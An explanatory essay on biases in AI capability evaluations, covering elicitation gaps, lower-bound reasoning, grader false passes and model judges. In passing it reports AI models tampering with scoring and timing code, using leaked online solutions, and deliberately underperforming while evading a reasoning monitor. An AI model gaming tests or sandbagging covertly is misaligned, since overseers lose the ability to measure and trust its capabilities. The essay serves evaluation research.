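# Upward biases in AI capability measurement, and whether they offset under-elicitation

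## What a capability score measures and which errors move it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, rather than what it tends to do. AI developers test their own models, and government institutes and independent groups also run evaluations. Some evaluations cover ordinary skills such as programming. Others cover skills that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and their results can affect whether a developer releases a model and with what restrictions. The result is usually a single number, which depends on many choices by the evaluator and can be too high or too low, though people tend to read it as a fact about the model.

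### From one attempt to a pass rate

In a coding test, for example, each task is a piece of software with a fault and an instruction to repair it. A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator runs it in a harness (often called a scaffold), software that supplies the prompts, runs the commands the model writes, feeds back the results and handles retries. The model works until it submits an answer or uses up its time or computing budget. A grader then marks the attempt as a pass or a fail. The grader can be a set of automatic checks, a human expert, or a second language model with a marking scheme. The score is the pass rate, which is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts.

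A capability score can depend heavily on the rule for counting successes. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent try. Scored on single tries, it gets 30%. If the evaluator gives it four tries and counts the task as solved when any of them works, it gets 76%, because all four fail only 24% of the time. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how often a single try succeeds, and the second measures how often at least one of four does.

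A capability score measures a model together with the setup used to test it. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) treats the thing under test as a configuration: base model, harness, tools, permitted actions, prompts, stopping rule, grader and budget. A claim about the model alone needs evidence from more than one configuration, such as runs of several models in each of several harnesses.

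### Random and systematic error

Two runs of the same test usually give slightly different scores because a model's output is partly random. More attempts reduce this random error. For n independent attempts with success probability p, the standard error of the pass rate is √(p(1−p)/n), so a hundred times as many attempts cuts it to a tenth.

A thousand more runs on the same fifty tasks will measure performance on those tasks more precisely, but they can't remove the error that comes from which tasks the evaluator happened to pick. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the fixed set of questions) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

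Unlike random error, systematic error doesn't shrink as you collect more data. Suppose a model really solves 40% of tasks, and the grader wrongly accepts one in ten of the failed attempts. The expected score is then 46%. With 100 attempts, the usual 95% interval around that score runs from about 36% to 56%, which includes the true 40%. With 10,000 attempts, it runs from about 45% to 47%, which excludes it. The extra data makes the evaluator more confident in a wrong score. Consistent results don't rule out systematic error either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time while systematically covering too little of what it should measure.

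### The score as an inference

Psychologists who test people have dealt with this problem for about a century, and some recent work on AI borrows from them. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is not a direct measurement of capability at all. It is an inference, and it already rests on a theory of what being capable means, usually one that nobody has written down. The theory behind most AI benchmarks is the simplest available, classical test theory:

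φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ the true score and ε an error that averages zero and has nothing to do with ability. If that were the whole story, averaging over enough attempts would recover θ. Jo and Wilson think AI systems break the assumption routinely, and they write a more realistic version for each test item i:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

The term s is the shift due to how the question is worded, r the shift due to settings such as how randomly the model picks words, and g the shift due to context such as standing instructions. Repeating the run under the same conditions removes none of them. For each question, a benchmark typically contains only the phrasing its author happened to write, so the wording shift remains even if it would average out over all the natural phrasings.

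Another theory on their list, the cognitive diagnostic model, splits capability into separate skills and allows for two kinds of error. A "slip" is a wrong answer from a test-taker who has all the skills the question needs. A "guess" is a right answer from one who lacks them, by luck or by a shortcut. If a model has the skills for a share m of the tasks, slips at rate s and guesses at rate g, its expected pass rate is m(1−s) + (1−m)g. If both error rates are 10%, a weak model with the skills for 20% of the tasks scores 26%, and a strong one with the skills for 80% scores 74%. The same test, with the same error rates, therefore overrates the weak model and underrates the strong one, which is probably a reason to doubt any general rule about which way scores err.

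### Three quantities a score could estimate

The error in a capability score is its distance from the quantity it is meant to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that users and policymakers care much more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. For dangerous capabilities, there are three plausible target quantities.

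One is how often the same model, with the same harness and budget, would succeed at more tasks like those tested.

Another is best achievable performance, or how well the model could do at such tasks if someone worked hard to get the most out of it. This can be far higher than typical performance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) cites an experiment with repeated trials in which the highest scores came from outputs that the model rarely produced, so it could solve the tasks but was unlikely to. Bringing out a model's best performance on a test is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods: better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, a better harness, and several copies of the model that criticise each other. According to the institute, research estimates that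 such methods improve performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

Under-elicitation means testing a model with weaker elicitation than a determined user could apply, so the score is too low. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance the test drew out and the best that anyone could have drawn out. In practice, its size depends on which user is considered, since, as the institute notes, malicious actors vary a lot in skill, knowledge and computing resources. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that must produce an upper bound on the score particular models will achieve. An ordinary pass rate doesn't guarantee such a bound, and many evaluators treat it as a lower bound instead.

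The remaining target is real-world effect, such as the number of actual networks compromised, or how much better people do at a laboratory procedure with the model than without it (known as uplift). *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term "predictive criterion validity" for whether a test score predicts such effects. Checking this requires evidence from outside the test.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. An evaluator sets a model 100 practice break-ins, each on a small computer system with one planted flaw, and the grader passes 40 of them. In five of those 40, the model never got in, so, leaving chance aside, its success rate on such tasks is 35%. A patient attacker with a better harness and a larger budget could get the same model to 60%. But if that attacker used it against 100 real companies, with staff watching the network and no guarantee that a flaw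 exists, only 15 break-ins would succeed. The 40% score is slightly too high as an estimate of success on such tasks, much too low for best achievable performance, and much too high for real-world effect.

### What pushes a score up, and what pushes it down

An upward bias is a systematic error that makes the score higher than the target quantity. The main ones are:

- Contamination: the model's training data included the test problems or their solutions, so it can recall an answer instead of working it out.
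- False passes: the grader accepts attempts that did not do the task.
- Cheating: the model exploits the test or breaks its rules instead of doing the task, for instance by switching off a check that its program would fail.
- Leaked hints: the task materials give away part of the solution, perhaps in the problem description or in a file that someone forgot to delete.
- Tuning to the test: the evaluator adjusts prompts or harness on the same tasks that produce the final score.
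- Easy proxy tasks: the test replaces the real activity of concern with something simpler or safer.

Contamination undermines testing because the test data are no longer independent of the model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists this independence among the conditions under which error on test data indicates the error to expect on new data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes the same concern as a gap between two distributions, the existing benchmark and an idealised version with contamination removed as far as possible. Only performance on the idealised version would count as real generalisation.

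The categories overlap, and the vocabulary is not settled. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. They divide it into "grader gaming" and "solution contamination". In solution contamination, the model gets the answer during the test, for example by searching the internet, rather than having seen it in training. The overlap can lead to double counting. When a model disables a check and the grader then accepts its work, the single inflated result is both a cheat and a false pass.

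Tuning to the test grows out of elicitation, which evaluators do to avoid scores that are too low. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, each giving the model a 40% chance on every task. If an evaluator tries each prompt once on the same 50 tasks and reports the best result, that result will average about 53%, even though the model has not improved. Picking the luckiest of 20 draws turns random error into an upward bias. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, suggests as a rule of thumb using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with a handful more for early exploration. It describes failing to keep these sets separate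 as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Downward biases make the score lower than the target quantity. The best known is under-elicitation. Another is the false fail, where the grader rejects an attempt that did the task. A model may also refuse a task that it could do, or hold back because it recognises a test. Technical faults can also lower the score, such as a tool crashing or a provider serving a degraded version of the model. The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, recommends that evaluators correct easily fixable failures at test time. The guide notes that the result may still be an underestimate if some fixable limitations go unnoticed, or an overestimate if the evaluator wrongly dismisses real failures as spurious.

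### Net error

With random error set aside, the bookkeeping is simple:

net error = score − target quantity = sum of upward biases − sum of downward biases

Applied to the invented break-in test, with its score of 40, it gives this:

| Target quantity | True value | Upward biases | Downward biases | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks like those tested | 35 | 5 (false passes) | 0 | +5 |
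| Best achievable performance | 60 | 5 (false passes) | 25 (under-elicitation) | −20 |
| Real-world effect | 15 | 5 (false passes) + 45 (easy proxy tasks) | 25 (under-elicitation) | +25 |

Some errors appear in one row and not in another. Weak elicitation is not an error if the target is the model's performance in that same harness, and easy tasks are not an error if the target is success on easy tasks. A net error therefore has no meaning without a stated target. The score and the target also need the same unit. This is a problem when the target is real-world effect, because nobody can subtract an uplift measured in a laboratory from a pass rate until someone works out how to convert one into the other.

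The sum is also a simplification because biases interact. A grader can only wrongly accept attempts that failed, so better elicitation, by reducing failures, also reduces the number of attempts that could falsely pass. The order in which the evaluator makes the corrections therefore changes the size of each entry but not the total.

### Why the direction matters

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or restricts a model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous capability, from false positives, where evaluators overestimate one. They argue that giving outside evaluators more access and more time would reduce both.

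Suppose a model scores 40% on the break-in test, but its best achievable score is 60%. If the developer's threshold is a best achievable score of 50%, taking the 40% at face value leads the developer to conclude that the model is below the threshold, which is a missed alarm. Suppose instead that the threshold is 30 successful break-ins per 100 real companies, and the model's true figure is 15. Using the same test score to estimate that figure puts the model over the threshold, which is a false alarm. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind such readings, including that the proxy tasks are valid and the elicitation is adequate, and to halt development if they can't.

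## The argument that test results are lower bounds

Many evaluators treat a test result as a lower bound on what an AI model can do. They reason that a model that completes a task can do it, but that one that fails might still have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or another tool. Similarly, someone who has once lifted 100 kilograms can lift at least that much, while someone who tried and failed might have managed it on another day or with a better grip.

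*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the full argument that test results are lower bounds. When a system completes a task, Barnett and Thiergart write, "we know for certain the AI system can do at least this much". A failure shows much less, because nobody has a principled way to check whether a test has drawn out everything a model can do. Further training or a new harness could turn the failure into a success. A model can also learn skills from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might manage them all once the prompt includes what it was missing. Safeguards therefore have to cover more than the capabilities the tests have shown, and Barnett and Thiergart don't think anyone can say how much more.

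Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse by people, where the only abilities that matter are those that people can bring out. If evaluators are better at this than any attacker, their failure is decent evidence that attackers would fail too. Evaluators might gain this advantage by testing versions of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning it for the dangerous task, provided nobody steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle but that current evaluations fall well short of it. They see no such exception for a model acting against its developer's wishes, since it might use abilities that no evaluator found.

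### A formal version

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn the argument into a statistical model. They place all tests on a single scale of danger, y, and estimate a model's danger by the highest level that the tests detect:

ŷ = sup(y : M(y) = 1)

Here M(y) = 1 means that the tests detected danger level y, and "sup" picks out the highest such level. Bova and colleagues describe this as seeking "a lower bound on how dangerous an AI system is". How close the estimate comes to the true level, yₜ, depends on the sensitivity r of the tests at each level of danger. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some value y is

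F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

If a model's true level is half a unit above a threshold and the tests have a constant sensitivity of 2 per unit, the integral is 1, and the tests miss the crossing with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%. Doubling the sensitivity reduces that probability to about 14%.

Bova and colleagues assume that an AI system fails every test above its true level, so in their model the estimate can be too low but never too high. That is a strong assumption for an estimate that depends entirely on the highest test passed. If there are ten tests above a system's true level, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is about 40%. A single false pass is enough to push the estimate above the true level, whereas an average over many tests would dilute the error.

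### The wording in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each major model. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), about a model that researches questions on the web, has a passage headed "Preparedness evaluations as a lower bound". In it, OpenAI argues that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or a different harness could bring out behaviour that its tests did not. Two months later, OpenAI (2025) used nearly the same sentence in the card for its models o3 and o4-mini.

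The sentence "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities" still appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

OpenAI doesn't always describe its results as lower bounds, though. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, it wrote that it tests models at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". It probably meant the most that users could get by turning up that one setting, which is compatible with the results being lower bounds, but a reader could easily take the scores as upper bounds on what the model can do.

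The July card also relies on a model's failure on a test to set an upper limit. OpenAI wanted to rule out Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, a large computing budget and had it attack widely used, well-defended software. In standard configurations, the model produced no working exploits of critical severity. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below Critical, and that the two weaker models must be as well. This may have been a reasonable judgement, but the lower-bound argument can't support it. A developer needs some kind of upper limit to decide whether to release a model, and test results can't provide one if they are only lower bounds.

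OpenAI deliberately raised some scores in the Astra card. Astra refuses many biology questions, which would make it look less capable than it is, so OpenAI counts every refusal as a success to get "a conservative upper bound on performance". On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, this raises the score from 63.33% to 90.00%, past the expert baseline of 80%. If refusals were the only problem, the score Astra would have got by answering everything would lie between those two figures. This range is more informative than a lower bound alone, but the general sentence about lower bounds needn't hold for the 90%.

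### Evidence that scores come out too low

The downward bias in test results can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. A later project, Naptime, put the same model in a new harness, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The gain from 71% to 100% comes from a more generous counting rule, but the rise from 5% to 71% is enough to show that the first score greatly understated what the model could do.

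A model can also hide an ability. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to do badly on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then checked whether a monitor reading Astra's written reasoning could spot the questions Astra had failed on purpose. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of them. It caught nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same instructions. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert underperformance reliably. The experiment shows that a score could be 16 points too low without the evaluators noticing, though it doesn't show that Astra holds back when nobody asks it to.

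Fine-tuning might recover a hidden ability, since it trains the model directly on the task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work for known types of security flaw, where people can supply correct examples. They don't think it can work for abilities beyond what people know how to do, because there would be no correct examples to train on.

Critics also complain that AI companies make too little effort to elicit their models' full capabilities, and publish too little for outsiders to check. OpenAI's practice gives the complaint some support. In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it tests the Pro version separately only "in certain cases", where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk. Still, a stronger setting doesn't always score higher. In the comparison results in the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 16.5% on a DNA design test, against 13.82% for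 GPT-5.5, but 0.0% on a protein-binding test, against 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

In academic research, the larger problem may be that papers test old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

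The size of that gap is less certain than its existence, because most papers don't give the date of their tests and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that do give a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. On elicitation, they found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclose whether the reasoning mode was on or off.

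An old model's score may be exactly right for that model rather than an underestimate. Readers go wrong when they take it as a fact about current AI, which is easy to do when, by the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They didn't rerun any of the studies with newer models, so the audit doesn't show how many of the conclusions would change.

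### Safety buffers

The usual remedy for scores that are too low is a safety buffer. A developer tests for an easier "precursor" capability that should appear before the dangerous one, and adds safeguards once a model has it. The gap between the two capabilities has to cover both what the tests failed to elicit and any progress made before the next round of testing. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both discuss such a buffer explicitly, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies on one implicitly.

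Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical because the distance between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be smaller than the developer assumed, so that the dangerous capability arrives between two rounds of tests. The two might also appear together, for instance because a single improvement in elicitation unlocks both. The size of the buffer is also hard to choose, because that requires an estimate of the elicitation gap. GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose by 66 percentage points with a new harness, so a buffer of 10 or 20 points would have been far too small.

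Setting an alarm threshold lower to allow for under-elicitation also increases the error when a score is already too high. Suppose a developer is worried about models that could score 60% or higher, and sets its alarm at 45% as a buffer. A model that could reach 65% but scores 50% correctly sets off the alarm. But a model that could reach only 42% also sets it off if false passes raise its score to 46%.

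### What the argument takes for granted

The lower-bound argument infers capability from a model's successes, so it holds only if those successes are genuine. OpenAI's deep research model could search the web while attempting capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the model must find a secret string in a deliberately vulnerable system. On professional-level challenges, it succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts. After OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online, the figure fell to 17.7%. Yet the model's system card describes its capture-the-flag results as likely "lower bounds on model capability". The inflated results still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high risk, so removing the contaminated attempts could only have strengthened that conclusion.

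A model can also fake a success without looking up the answer. METR, which tested o3 before its release, found that the model had tampered with the scoring function in 5 out of 24 attempts at a task to speed up a program. In some cases it altered the timing code so that the program appeared to run implausibly fast. According to OpenAI, METR scored such attempts as zero. A model can also use an unintended hint. On a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, some interim versions of Astra worked out from the name of a variable that only one of the five candidates was correct.

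The grader also has to be accurate, and small error rates matter more when a model gets many tries. In its capture-the-flag tests, OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. False passes are unlikely there because the model must produce a secret string, which is hard to do by accident. But if a grader wrongly accepted 2% of failed attempts, a model with no ability would appear to solve about 21% of tasks under the same rule.

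Even a genuine and correctly graded success only shows that the model can do the task in the test. OpenAI says these exercises are far from real hacking because the task is well defined, it comes with a hint, and the participant knows that a vulnerability exists. The results for o3 suggest that these differences matter a lot. It solved 59% of the professional-level challenges within 12 attempts, but it couldn't complete either of two simulated network attacks unless OpenAI gave it code containing part of the solution. Someone who took the 59% as a lower bound on o3's ability to attack networks would have greatly overestimated that ability.

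### One success and a 60% success rate

The argument works best for claims that a model can do something at all. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, but ten of those passes turn out to be false. A success rate depends on every attempt, so each false pass makes it less accurate, and here the corrected rate is 50%. The claim that the model can solve at least one of the tasks still holds, because 50 genuine successes remain, and failures on other tasks can't refute it.

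A success rate also depends on which tasks the evaluator chose. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a test set should do about as well on other questions from that set, but that real-world tasks don't come from a test set. They add that real-world performance could be significantly higher. It could also be significantly lower if the test consists of short exercises with clear instructions. Even if the real-world tasks were similar and the test had no bias, 60% would not be a lower bound, because random error with 50 tasks gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 74%.

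The fallback claim that a model "succeeded once" is often too weak to be useful. If a dangerous project has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, all five succeed in about one attempt in 400. That may be enough for a hacker who can retry easily and can tell when an attack has worked, but it is much less useful to someone whose every attempt takes weeks in a laboratory. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI uses a similar argument to justify a 30% threshold on the protein-binding test, saying that biological experiments are expensive and that errors compound over their many steps. A single success can't show that a model has reached such a threshold.

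## Graders that pass wrong answers in agent benchmarks

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using the tools in its harness. Its output may be an edited program, a changed database or a few paragraphs of text, and there is rarely a single right answer to compare it with. Benchmark builders therefore have to choose a checkable proxy for success. All the usual proxies accept some failed attempts and reject some good ones.

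| Grader | What it checks | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Whether the reply equals or contains the expected words | The agent lists every possible answer | The agent words a right answer differently |
| Comparison of final states | Whether a database or set of files ends up as it should | The agent reaches the right end state without doing the work | A valid solution leads to a state that the developers didn't foresee |
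| Program tests | Whether the agent's code behaves correctly on chosen inputs | The tests skip the inputs that break the code | A test demands a detail the task never mentioned, or fails at random |
| Model judge | Whether a second language model thinks the attempt succeeded | The judge believes a confident but wrong reply | The judge penalises a harmless habit |

### An audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, collected 17 popular agent benchmarks and assessed ten of them with a three-part checklist of yes-or-no items. The first part covers outcome validity, which means that a pass shows the agent did the task. The second covers task validity, which means that an agent can do the task if, and only if, it has the skill being tested. The third covers reporting. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults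 in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten in reporting. Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, met every item on outcome and task validity but had no measures against contamination.

Some of the items take little work to satisfy. One is met if the developers published the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Only one benchmark in ten had a comparable result.

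The audit measured errors in both directions, and several of its figures need careful reading. KernelBench asks models to write fast code for graphics chips, and its grader tests the code on random numbers but never varies the shape or memory layout of the data. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflates scores by 31 percentage points. The summary of a talk by one of them, Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, instead gives 31% as the share of programs graded correct that were wrong. These are different quantities, because if a grader accepts 60% of programs and 31% of those are wrong, the score is only about 19 points too high.

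OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, scored one agent too low because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. The changes broke the grading of 13 of the 46 tasks in its web browser section. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the agent's score by 28 percentage points. That figure is probably a maximum, because 13 is 28% of 46, and the agent would have had to solve all 13 broken tasks to lose that much.

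WebArena, a test of web browsing, uses a model judge for some tasks. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered with a 45-minute walk and an 8-minute drive, which adds up to 53 minutes, and the judge passed it. The audit found that WebArena's grading faults raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

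### The agent that did nothing

τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and, for some tasks, searches the agent's replies for required text. In an example from *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, the agent passes if it processes the right return, changes nothing else, and mentions the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

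Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible. A customer might demand a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should check the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) reports 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks, so these rates equal about 19 and 7 tasks. An agent that prints the whole database also passes tasks where the required text is as short as "4", which raises the pass rates to 40% and 9.6%, or about 20 and 11 tasks.

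An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, below the agent that did nothing. The idle agent's score was 38%, which Zhu and colleagues list as the amount by which the fault overestimates performance, but it can't be subtracted from other agents' scores to correct them. GPT-4o must have failed some of the 19 tasks that the idle agent passed, presumably by changing a record it should have left alone. Where it passed one, it may have looked up the ticket and properly refused, but the grader gives the same score to an agent that does nothing. The inflation in GPT-4o's 35% could be anywhere from nothing to the whole score.

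### The correction to CVE-Bench

The audit's most relevant case for dangerous capabilities is *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether agents can break into web applications. It uses rebuilt versions of 40 applications with publicly documented critical flaws. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as crashing the site, altering its database or logging in as the administrator. The best agents succeeded on 13% of the applications when given five attempts and a description of the flaw.

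Accepting any of the eight goals is realistic, since a real attacker needs to achieve only one. But it also means that one faulty check can pass a failed attempt. If each of the eight checks wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, independently of the others, about 15% of failed attempts will pass overall.

The 2025 audit found two bad checks. The first was for an attack in which the intruder tells a database to pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, then works out the contents from the delays. The grader only searched the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting that word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it as a command. This inflated performance by 32.5%. The second check was meant to detect whether an agent had tricked the web application into contacting a forbidden server, but agents could contact that server themselves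 because it was on the same internal network. Success rates fell by 10% after the developers fixed this.

On 40 tasks, those figures correspond to 13 and 4 tasks. The audit's abstract rounds the first figure to 33%, and the introduction makes clear that this means percentage points. A score of 13% can't be 32.5 points too high, so the figure can't be a correction to the 13% in the original paper. It presumably comes from other agents or a different version of the benchmark.

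Later results may still be affected by the fault. OpenAI reported a score of 90% on CVE-Bench in its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, seven months after the audit described the problem. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents, lists that score as a result on version 1.0 and notes that version 2.0 included the fixes.

CVE-Bench may also mark successful attacks as failures. Bulanek (2026) reports in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* that the grader crashed on several applications his agent claimed to have exploited, and that the harness recorded the crashes as failed attacks. Bulanek runs a security company that was testing its own agent, so this needs independent confirmation.

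### When false passes and false fails cancel

A grader that makes both kinds of mistake can push a score either way, and the direction depends partly on the model. Let s be the true solve rate, a the share of unsolved attempts that the grader wrongly accepts, and b the share of solved attempts that it wrongly rejects. The grader accepts 1−b of the solved attempts and a of the unsolved ones, so

pass rate = s(1−b) + (1−s)a

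Subtracting s gives the bias:

bias = (1−s)a − sb = a − s(a+b)

This is positive only when s is below a/(a+b). The formula has the same form as the earlier one for slips and guesses, except that the mistakes are now the grader's instead of the test-taker's. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the crossover point is one third:

| True solve rate | Solved and accepted | Unsolved but accepted | Score | Bias |
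|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 8% | 24% | +4 |
| 33.3% | 26.7% | 6.7% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 60% | 48% | 4% | 52% | −8 |

The grader overstates the weak model's score because that model produces many failures that can be wrongly accepted, and it understates the strong model's score because that model produces many successes that can be wrongly rejected. These errors shrink the measured difference between the models from 40 points to 28.

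Giving a model several tries raises the crossover. Suppose the stronger model always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. It gets four tries at each task and passes if the grader accepts any of them. If the grader's mistakes are independent from try to try, it almost never rejects all four correct solutions, but it accepts at least one of four wrong ones 34% of the time. The score becomes 74%, and the crossover rises above 99%. The mistakes are often not independent, since a fixed set of tests will accept the same wrong program every time, so the real effect is probably smaller.

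If evaluators know a and b, and together they come to less than 1, they can run the formula backwards:

s = (pass rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges in commercial use, argues that evaluators should use a judge's measured error rate to correct the score, not just report the error rate next to it. For example, if CVE-Bench wrongly accepted a third of failed attacks and rejected no successful ones, a score of 90% would correspond to a true rate of 85%.

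The correction is easy to apply in the wrong direction. Zhu and colleagues give a worked example for BIRD, a test of writing database queries, in which 11.65% of the reference answers were wrong. They put this rate, e, and the published score, p, into e + (1−2e)p, which is the pass-rate formula with a = b = e, and the top entry's score falls from 74.9% to about 69%. But that formula converts a true rate into a score, and solving it for the true rate gives about 82%. Their calculation would be right if wrong references were equally common among passes and fails. That seems unlikely, because a wrong reference mostly causes the grader to reject correct queries. Equal error rates don't fit the data either, because the lowest entry scored 6.3%, which would be impossible if the grader accepted 11.65% of wrong queries.

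### How often model judges pass bad work

Researchers usually check model judges against human experts, who don't always agree with each other. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students labelled 931 runs by phone agents as successes or failures, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. Some of a judge's apparent mistakes will therefore be errors in the human labels.

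Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, reanalysed 1,106 expert-labelled runs by web agents. The 14 model-based graders accepted an average of 12.4% of failed runs on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved.

Some judges are too strict almost as often as they are too lenient. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, one judge was more lenient than human annotators on 79 grading criteria and stricter on 69. A second judge was too lenient on 188 criteria in the same runs, and its average score was 0.83, compared with 0.70 from humans. Judges also seem to grade more accurately when the questions are narrow. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge that assessed small subgoals one at a time agreed closely with a human, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.84 and 0.92. That check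 covered only 73 subgoals and counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

The information a judge receives can matter more than which model is used as the judge. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged the original correct runs just as often. When the same model checked every step, it caught all the faults of these types and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Comparing a judge with humans won't reveal this problem if the humans are missing the same information. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the experts received the same information as the judge, so their agreement with it can't show whether that information was enough.

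### Error rates that rise with ability

False-pass rates are highest for code. Li used three models to judge whether software repairs by 35 public agents worked. The agents had all attempted the same 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The models saw each problem and the proposed change but couldn't run any code. Li compared their verdicts with those of the benchmark's own tests, which also contain errors. Human review of the repairs is still pending.

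| Judge | Median false-pass rate | Range across agents | Median false-fail rate | Crossover from the medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% | 87% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% | 64% |

The crossover column applies the formula above to Li's medians. The agents solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the tasks, according to the benchmark's tests. If the error rates were constant, Gemini and GPT-5 mini would overrate every agent, while GPT-6 Sol would overrate the weaker ones and underrate the strongest.

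The rates vary widely. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed repairs from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. This is probably because a strong agent's failures look more like successes, though Li's data show only the association.

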